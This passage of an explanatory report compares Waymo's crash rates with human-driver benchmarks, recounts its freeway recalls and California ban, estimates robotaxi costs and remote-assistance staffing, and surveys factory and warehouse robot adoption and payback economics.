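| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
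|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways, then give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The analysts also raise the benchmark for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% are not reported to the police. They do not make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or in which an airbag deploys.

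That benchmark affects the results a good deal. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes is similar across cities, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. So Waymo's reduction against the benchmark is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, even though its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco.

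Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers used the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The June 2026 figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this kind against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

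A company's analysis of its own product needs an outside check, which Teoh and colleagues provided in July 2026. The three researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report very minor bumps that human drivers would never report, so counting every report would make the cars look worse than they are. The researchers therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

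This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

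The IIHS study makes the overall result more convincing because it reaches a similar figure for injuries from quite different data. Its human benchmark for San Francisco was only 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark in Waymo's own analysis. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, gave no extra weight to the busiest streets and did not adjust for unreported crashes. But they also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes, because they doubted that people would call the police over a complaint of pain if they then left the scene. Waymo's overall injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, almost the same reduction as the company had found.

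Some of this advantage arises because nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt when they crashed. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction. But the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars can beat the average driver without being as safe as a sober, attentive one.

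*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This did not require mileage figures, so Jang could include companies that do not publish them. Jang used a language model to sort written crash reports by type, then compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was also much smaller.

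In rear-end crashes, human drivers are equally likely to hit or be hit. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Jang found no sign that driverless cars were braking so sharply that drivers behind ran into them, which would make this ratio look better than it should. The driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind.

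Jang's results depend partly on how companies describe their own crashes. Contact data showed the driverless car striking another vehicle in 26 cases, but the language model, using the companies' accounts, identified only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data for rear-end crashes. Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes. The method cannot show whether any company crashes less often than people do.

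None of these studies shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries because its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. The 95% reduction in this combined category implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. That is strong evidence about the two outcomes together, but the result for deaths alone could be different.

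The IIHS figures are too limited to show whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the streets studied, or about 1.1 per 50 million, the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but by the zero-failure formula, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo had been in only two, the difference would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence standard.

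Waymo has also tested its software on simulated versions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator and cover only crashes that human drivers had.

### Failures that crash statistics miss

Several of Waymo's worst failures would not appear in the comparisons above, because a driverless car can do something dangerous without hitting anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, issued in May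 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

A recall of this kind usually means a software update, but Waymo did not yet have a full repair for flooding. According to NHTSA, it tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. These changes reduced the operational design domain, which made the cars safer without making them any better at handling floods. An operator can often do this when a failure depends on the weather or the type of road, though this makes the service less useful.

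Waymo cars had more trouble on freeways. According to The Washington Times (2026), they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a passenger's post describing a car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from the police.

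Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The company gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

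The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

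Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only five areas that had them. It continued to test on freeways with employees behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. The cars were still off freeways at the end of November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

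Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, which is a fair point about harm so far. Its claim that the episodes were largely isolated is harder to accept, because several cars running the same software failed in the same way on the same day, as they had in the San Francisco power cut. The fix had also seemed good enough to put the cars back on freeways, but it failed about three months later. The published comparisons cover Waymo's record on city streets and leave out freeways, so they can't establish how safe its cars are on freeways.

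A driverless car can often stop safely on a city street when its software can't interpret a situation, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a serious crash. Freeways are therefore harder in this respect, even though they have no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars. The danger of stopping may partly explain why the software was so unlikely to give way to a line of cones.

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco's fire chief complained in 2023 that Waymo and Cruise cars had done so dozens of times. A blocked fire engine does not count as a crash, even if someone is hurt because help arrives late. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car helped cause them. The human benchmark excludes them too, so the comparison is fair, but both figures understate the harm.

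### Other operators and driverless trucks

Other companies' progress is harder to judge because only Waymo published enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's safety results may not hold for other companies.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the employee sat in the driver's seat. Tesla began running some Austin rides with no employee on board in January 2026. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described Tesla as testing driverless vehicles and Waymo as the largest company offering robotaxis. Whether a supervisor is on board matters when comparing ride totals, because a supervised service can grow long before its software is reliable enough to drive alone.

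Amazon's Zoox went straight to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over in the ordinary way. Its service opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began taking riders from a waiting list in San Francisco that November. Rides were free at first because the vehicle does not meet federal design standards written for cars with human drivers, and Zoox did not yet have the exemption it needed to charge.

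The Chinese services are much larger than Zoox's. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million rides with no one at the wheel in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 in one week that October. Pony.ai and WeRide also run cars without drivers in several Chinese cities, and WeRide does so in Abu Dhabi. Waymo is therefore not an exception. But neither the IIHS study nor Jang's covers these companies' rides outside the US, because both rely on crash reports that companies file only for US roads.

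Trucks are further behind. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, although Aurora said the observer was not there to drive. Kodiak had already delivered driverless trucks for use in the oilfields of West Texas, where they ran on private roads with little traffic. Waymo has kept to city streets since November to avoid construction zones, but long-distance trucks can't do this because they spend most of their time on freeways.

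## What it takes for driverless rides to pay

A driverless car can be safe enough for the public and still lose money on every ride. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Waymo's cars do, because its parent company, Alphabet, combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses in a division called Other Bets. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Some of that loss comes from engineering and opening new cities, and Alphabet does not publish how much comes from carrying passengers. Investors still expect the business to pay eventually. They put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026, and in October the company took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion.

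### The cost of a driven mile

Removing the driver saves a wage but leaves the operator with work that drivers used to do. Brooks points out that a taxi or Uber driver deals with small problems on the spot. Waymo needs people at its depots to clean the cars and plug them in. It also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

Waymo does not publish what its cars cost to buy or run, but some of its operating figures allow a rough estimate. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. The average car therefore drove about 190 miles and gave about 19 rides a day. The table combines these figures with assumed prices.

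| Cost | Assumption | Per driven mile |
|---|---|---|
| Car, sensors and computers | $120,000, lasting 300,000 miles | $0.40 |
| Cleaning and plugging in | One hour of work per car per day at $30 | $0.16 |
| Electricity | 0.4 kilowatt-hours per mile at $0.25 each | $0.10 |
| Remote staff | 70 people on duty at all hours at $30 an hour | $0.09 |
| Crashes and insurance | Six collisions per million miles at $10,000 each | $0.06 |
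| Total | | $0.81 |

Only the mileage, the number of remote staff and the collision rate come from Waymo's operations. Waymo reported the collision rate in California for the third quarter of 2026, and it includes even the slightest contact. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes should help keep claims down, but a single death could cost far more than $10,000, and an insurer would charge for that risk.

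Depots, repairs and roadside help would add to the total, so $1 a mile is a convenient round number. The price and life of the car matter most. A $300,000 car that lasted only 200,000 miles would cost $1.50 a mile, nearly twice the table's total.

Fares are also uncertain. An unofficial profile, *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, puts the average at about $18. It also reports about 25 trips a day per car, well above the 19 implied by Waymo's own totals, so its fare figure may be wrong too. California rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter, so if the average fare there was about $18, passengers paid roughly $4.24 for each mile they rode.

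### Driving with nobody on board

An operator pays for every mile its cars drive but collects fares only for the miles passengers ride. California requires operators to report miles in three categories: waiting for a request or moving to a better position, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. Hubbard found that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026 and completed 4.08 million rides. Its cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

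The effect on cost is simple to calculate:

cost per occupied mile = cost per driven mile / (1 − empty share)

Assuming a constant cost of $1 per mile driven, each occupied mile cost $1.70 in the second quarter and $1.92 in the third, a 13% increase.

Waymo's cars drove most of the extra empty miles before they were assigned a ride. Monthly totals from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the state's filings, show that the cars drove 7.4 million miles without an assigned ride in the second quarter. Hubbard reports a 50% rise in such miles, which brings them to about 11 million, or a third of Waymo's driving in California. The share of miles driven on the way to pick-ups stayed at about 15%.

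Hubbard suggests three possible reasons. The fleet may have grown faster than demand in a weak summer, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or it may have distributed its cars less efficiently while its freeway service was only partly restored. The first two problems would result from growth, and Waymo could reduce them by adding cars more slowly. The third would result from unreliable software, which had led Waymo to pause its freeway rides.

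Rides followed the same timing, averaging about 288,000 a week in July and August and about 357,000 in September, after Waymo had begun returning to freeways. Other things changed over those months, so the return to freeways may explain only part of the increase. The third-quarter figures end before Waymo suspended freeway rides again in November.

A longer record gives some idea of how far the share of miles driven empty could fall. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim studied 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried passengers for only 36% of the miles in the first month. That share reached 55% to 57% by mid-2025, then stopped rising even though the number of rides kept growing. By the end of 2025, more riders and cars had shortened the average wait between trips to about 18 minutes.

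Ordinary ride-hailing cars also drive many miles without a paying passenger, more than 40% of their total by an estimate Abdelhalim cites. But Uber drivers usually supply their own cars and pay for their own empty miles, while Waymo pays for all of its cars' empty miles. Better driving software would do little to reduce this cost, because empty miles depend mostly on where and when people want rides.

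Even so, the fares could cover the running costs. At the third quarter's share of empty miles, the table's 81 cents becomes $1.55 per occupied mile, far below $4.24. With the $300,000 car, it becomes $3.67, which leaves little to pay for depots and repairs. Whether a driverless ride makes money could therefore depend on facts about the car that Waymo keeps private.

### What remote staff do

*Remote assistance* is advice that a remote worker gives a vehicle when it sends a request for help. It differs from *teleoperation*, in which the person controls the vehicle directly. Waymo relies on remote assistance, and its staff do not watch particular cars for problems.

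The software asks for help when it meets a situation it finds ambiguous, such as an obstacle blocking the lane, and it may ask even if it could safely continue alone. The request goes to an available agent trained in that type of request, who may confirm what the car is seeing or suggest a path. The software then decides whether to follow the advice. Other requests are more routine, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Waymo told Congress that agents answer within seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

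Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes one exception to the rule against remote control. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said the staff had done this only in training as of February 2026.

About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time that month, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so there were fewer than 43 active cars per agent. In China, by contrast, regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

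The difference greatly affects the cost of a ride. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At an assumed $30 an hour, that costs about $353,000, or 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. With one person for every three cars, 1,000 people would be on duty and the cost would be $12.60 a ride, most of an $18 fare. Waymo's actual cost may be below 88 cents, since about half of its agents work in the Philippines, where wages are lower.

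California's data partly show how often the cars need help. Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. But each ride involved more empty driving, so stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.

The count of these stops leaves out requests that are answered quickly. In 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission defined a stoppage as a case in which a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for at least 30 seconds (for fleet totals) or two minutes (for reports on individual incidents). A request answered in five seconds meets neither standard. The count can also include stops where the car didn't need help, and Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether it did.

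### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies were more open about what their staff may do. Gerardo Interiano, an Aurora executive, wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that its staff cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway if nobody answers its request. Tesla lets staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. An intervention at Tesla can therefore involve much more human control than one at Waymo, so simply counting interventions would not compare the two fairly.

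Waymo gave a similar reason for withholding its figures. In its letter, which Markey published with Interiano's, Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of the software's performance, since the cars often ask for advice they turn out not to need. This is a reasonable point, because a company that programmed its cars to ask more readily might look worse while being safer. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led a person to change the car's plan, which would have addressed much of this objection. Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret as well.

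Markey's staff also looked at the quality of the remote assistants' advice. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. It requires those in the Philippines to hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but this has limited relevance to Waymo because its assistants do not steer or brake.

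Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, even though every company assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice. The low hourly cost of remote assistance therefore leaves out the risk that a hurried or poorly trained agent will turn a cautious stop into a violation.

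### When many cars ask at once

An operator can base staffing on average demand as long as cars need help independently of one another. Suppose a fleet makes an average of 100 requests a minute. The standard deviation is about 10, the square root of 100, so a team that can answer 130 requests a minute will almost always keep up. Larger fleets need proportionally less spare capacity. At an average of 400 requests a minute, the standard deviation is about 20, so 15% spare capacity gives the same protection as 30% does at 100 requests.

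This reasoning fails when one event causes many cars to request help at once. If demand jumps to 200 requests a minute and the team can answer only 130, the backlog grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five minutes. Cars that stop while they wait can also block the cars behind them, which may then need help too.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut reached nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the commission that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service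 at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some caused by ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The software could usually handle a dark junction, but the company could not answer all the cars' requests for confirmation quickly enough.

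Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Philip Koopman called the stalls an "operational management failure". His work on rare surprises suggested that such events would keep occurring. Brooks blamed the design. He regards the confirmation check as a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars.

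Keeping ten times as many agents always on duty to cover the worst hour would cost about $8.80 a ride at the wage assumed above, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often, and an automatic alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase.

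These changes should help in the next power cut. The alert may also give Waymo time to take cars off the road before a backlog forms. The changes would help less in a disaster with a different cause, such as an earthquake that damages the mobile network. Brooks asks whether the gig workers who rescue stranded cars could receive instructions then, or would be busy looking after themselves.

### Does the intervention rate decide profitability?

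Brooks predicted in 2025 that the rate of human intervention would determine whether driverless taxis make money. At one operator for every three cars, he would clearly be right. At Waymo's ratio, remote agents' pay is too small to decide whether the service is profitable. Seventy agents working around the clock at $30 an hour cost about $50,000 a day, while Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost about $22 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo may have added many agents since February, and some of the division's losses come from other businesses, but neither is likely to close a gap of more than 400 to 1.

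Brooks's case is stronger if intervention includes all the human work that keeps the cars running. In the cost table, an hour of cleaning and charging per car comes to about $1.60 a ride, nearly twice the cost of the remote agents. Roadside help probably costs less than either, unless many cars need towing. If 4% of California's remote assistance stops, roughly the share that needed retrieval during the power cut, led to a $20 visit, the average cost would be about 3 cents a ride. A car gets just as dirty however well it drives, so how often it needs remote help is a poor guide to most of this labour.

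Waymo told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. Stops per mile in California did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026. This does not refute Waymo's claim, because stops are only some of the requests, two quarters is a short period, and Waymo was preparing to enter new areas at the time. If requests per mile stay flat, Waymo will need more agents roughly in proportion to its mileage. It could probably afford them, but their cost per mile would not fall as the fleet grew.

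The intervention rate also leaves out mistakes that a car makes without requesting help. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone may never send a request, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides because of failures of this kind. A low intervention rate is good for profits only if the cars request help when they need it.

Alphabet could settle much of this by publishing Waymo's financial results for one established city. Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2018, so its results there would include relatively little of the cost of expansion. They would show whether fares in a mature service cover the cost of the cars, the staff and the miles driven without passengers.

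## Industrial and warehouse robots

Factory owners can rearrange the workplace to suit a robot, which Waymo can't do with city streets. Engineers can fence people out, keep the lighting constant and make every part arrive at the same spot. Under those conditions, robots have worked dependably since General Motors installed the first one in 1961. The main obstacle to wider use in factories is the cost of creating these conditions for each new job. Warehouses fall between factories and streets, because their owners control the building but not the enormous variety of goods that customers order.

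### What the world's factory robots do

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit body that represents robot makers and related organisations, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 and over twice as many as seven years earlier. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that factories installed 603,000 new robots in 2025, compared with 254,000 in 2015.

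| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% |

China installed more robots than the rest of the world combined. It already had about 2 million in use, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). South Korea has the most robots relative to its manufacturing workforce, with 1,066 per 10,000 employees, compared with 469 in Germany and a world average of 152 (IFR, 2026). That is about nine employees per robot in South Korea and about 66 worldwide.

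The installation figures come mainly from the robot makers, most of whom report their sales to the federation, according to IFR's *Sources and methods* (2025). The total of 5 million robots in use relies on estimates for most countries, which the federation makes by adding up the installations of the previous 12 years, according to Our World in Data. If factories keep their robots longer than that, the true number is higher.

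In these statistics, an industrial robot is a programmable machine that handles objects and moves along or around at least three axes. Most are arms. This excludes driverless cars, as well as the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses, which the federation lists separately as service robots. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. The real total is probably higher, because the federation does not adjust for companies that fail to report. Only 293 of the 944 manufacturers it knew of supplied figures for 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025).

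More than half of new industrial robots do handling work, such as loading and unloading machines and stacking boxes on pallets. HolonIQ's *Installations of industrial robots by application globally, 2023 (Thousands of Installations)* (2024) lists nearly 300,000 handling robots installed in 2023. Most of the others weld, assemble, paint or apply glue.

Most buyers are companies that make large numbers of the same thing. In China, electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). According to preliminary figures reported by Manufacturing Dive (2026), carmakers bought more than a third of the robots installed in the United States, though food producers and warehouses accounted for much of the growth.

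### How engineers build a robot cell

A factory that buys a robot arm gets a machine that can move very precisely to specified positions. To make it do a job, the factory usually hires an integrator, a firm that designs and installs everything around the arm. The finished installation is called a *robot cell*. For example, a cell might load steel blanks into a lathe and take out the finished parts.

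The integrator starts by weighing the blanks, timing the lathe and choosing an arm with enough reach and strength. A conventional arm cannot search a crate for the next blank, so the integrator designs a tray or feeder that presents every blank in the same place and at the same angle, and a gripper to fit the blank. The finished part has a different shape, so it may need a second gripper.

An engineer then programs the arm, either by steering it to each position with a handheld controller and saving that position, or by planning the movements in a simulated copy of the cell and correcting them on site. The movements are often easy to program, but the program also has to exchange signals with the lathe so that the arm never reaches in while the door is closed or the spindle is turning. It needs a response to each fault the engineer can foresee, such as an empty tray, a dropped part or a metal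 shaving that keeps the blank from sitting flat. Detecting each fault usually requires a sensor. When something unforeseen happens, the cell stops until a person fixes the problem.

Guarding comes next, because a conventional arm cannot tell that a person is in its way and can easily kill someone. The integrator lists the ways in which the cell could injure people and then adds fences, gates that stop the arm when they open, and light curtains, which stop it when somebody breaks a beam. A light curtain has to be far enough away for the arm to stop before a person reaches it:

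distance = approach speed × stopping time + an allowance for reach

Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop, its light curtain has to be 0.8 metres away, plus a safety allowance. Heavier loads and faster movements lengthen the stopping time, so a more productive cell may need more floor space. Some newer arms limit their speed and force enough to work beside people without a fence, but they do less work per hour. An arm holding something sharp may still need a fence.

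Finally, the integrator tests the cell in its own workshop, takes it apart, rebuilds it at the factory and tests it again with real parts at full speed. The factory may lose production during the installation, and its staff have to learn to run the cell and clear its faults.

The price of the arm affects very little of this work. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the robots that factories install in a year at $16.7 billion, which is about $31,000 each when divided by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024. IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026) gives annual sales of $50 billion for robot systems with their software and surrounding equipment, which suggests that customers spend two dollars on the rest of the system for every dollar they spend on the robot. This ratio is rough because the larger figure may include other kinds of robot. That figure is also so close to three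 times the smaller one that it may be a rule of thumb rather than a separate count.

Integration costs vary widely between jobs, and much of the money buys things that are useless for any other job. If the factory switches to a different part, it may be able to keep the arm and the fence, but it needs a new gripper, tray, positions and tests. A carmaker can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of identical car bodies. At $90,000, integration adds 9 cents to the cost of each part in a run of a million, but $9 in a run of 10,000. A workshop that makes fifty of something before switching to something else will usually do better to pay a person, even when a robot could easily do the task.

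The federation expects easier programming, better cameras and AI to bring these costs down. It represents companies that sell robots, so it has reason to be optimistic, but it is plausible that these advances would reduce costs. If a camera can locate a blank lying at any angle, the robot doesn't need a precise tray. Robots that learn tasks from examples, which the next section covers, could remove more of the engineering.

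### When a robot pays for itself

A robot has paid for itself once it has saved as much in wages as it cost to buy and install:

payback time in hours = (robot price + integration cost) / (hourly labour cost × (speed − help))

Here *speed* is the robot's output as a fraction of a person's, and *help* is the fraction of a worker's time spent refilling the robot's trays, clearing its jams and handling the pieces it cannot.

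In an illustrative case, a $30,000 robot that completely replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six months of single shifts. If integration costs another $90,000, the robot works at half human speed, and it needs help that takes up 10% of a worker's time, the factory spends $120,000 and saves only $12 an hour. Payback then takes 10,000 hours, which is five years of single shifts, or about 14 months if the robot runs day and night.

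| Change to the 10,000-hour example | Payback time in hours |
|---|---|
| Integration is free | 2,500 |
| The robot works at full human speed | 4,400 |
| The robot needs no help | 8,000 |
| Help takes 30% of a worker's time | 20,000 |
| Labour costs $10 an hour | 30,000 |

With these inputs, free integration would shorten the payback time more than any improvement to the robot itself. A robot that never needed help would still take 8,000 hours to pay for itself. But the amount of help a robot needs matters much more when it is slow. A robot that works at half human speed and takes up half of a worker's time saves no labor, so it never pays for itself, however cheap it is.

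The formula also shows why a short production run is risky. If the factory changes its product after 4,000 hours, the robot has saved $48,000, little more than half the integration cost. The owner loses money even if the arm has no wear and can be used immediately for another job.

Repairs, electricity and interest would lengthen all of these payback times. Fewer defects and injuries would shorten them, as would running a night shift that the factory cannot staff. Some suppliers now rent robots instead of selling them, which the federation thinks makes robots considerably easier to adopt. Renting moves the risk of a short production run to the supplier, who can send the arm to another customer, but somebody still has to pay for the gripper and the programming.

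### An order's journey through a warehouse

Amazon has automated its warehouses more than most companies, and its fleet shows which parts of the work were easy to automate. Scott Dresser, a vice president of its robotics business, said in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots, most of which move goods. Only a few thousand, less than 1% of the fleet, are arms that pick up products or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

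When goods arrive at a warehouse, people usually open the cartons and put each item into any shelf compartment with room for it, while a computer records the location. The top compartments in Amazon's shelves are about 2.4 metres up, so staff have needed ladders to reach them. Amazon developed Vulcan, its newest robot arm, partly so that staff would not have to climb. Vulcan has cameras and force sensors, so it can push other items aside without crushing them.

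**Transport.** In older warehouses, people walk long distances to collect what customers have ordered. Amazon removed most of that walking after it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Kiva's low, flat robots slide under a whole shelf, lift it and carry it to a person at a workstation. This avoids the hard problem of having a robot pick up individual items, because the robot handles only the shelf, which is always the same shape.

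Later versions were stronger and cheaper to make. Hercules, which reached six European sites within three months in 2017, carries about 567 kilograms. It has half as many parts as its predecessor and is about 20 centimetres high instead of 30. In June 2026, Amazon announced a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European network, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

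**Picking.** Once the shelf arrives, a person still finds the right item and takes it out at most workstations. Amazon said in 2025 that its Vulcan robot could handle about 75% of the types of items it stocks, at speeds comparable to those of its staff. Huxiu reports that in actual use between January and March that year, Vulcan tried to take out 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690 of them, or 90.9%. About 19.4% of requests had already gone to people because the software could not plan a way to reach the item. If all the other requests led to an attempt, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests.

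A success rate of 90.9% is barely one nine of reliability, far too low for a driverless car. Vulcan can be useful at that level because a failed pick rarely hurts anyone and a person can finish the job. But the shelf then has to make an extra trip to a human workstation, which takes up a mobile robot and adds to the traffic on the warehouse floor. These figures are from Vulcan's first months of use, and it may have improved since. It started work in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025, and Amazon expects to use it more widely in 2027.

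Another arm, Sparrow, combines leftover stock from half-empty containers into fewer ones to save space. Amazon designed it for a catalogue of hundreds of millions of items and uses a large pretrained model to avoid writing separate rules for each product.

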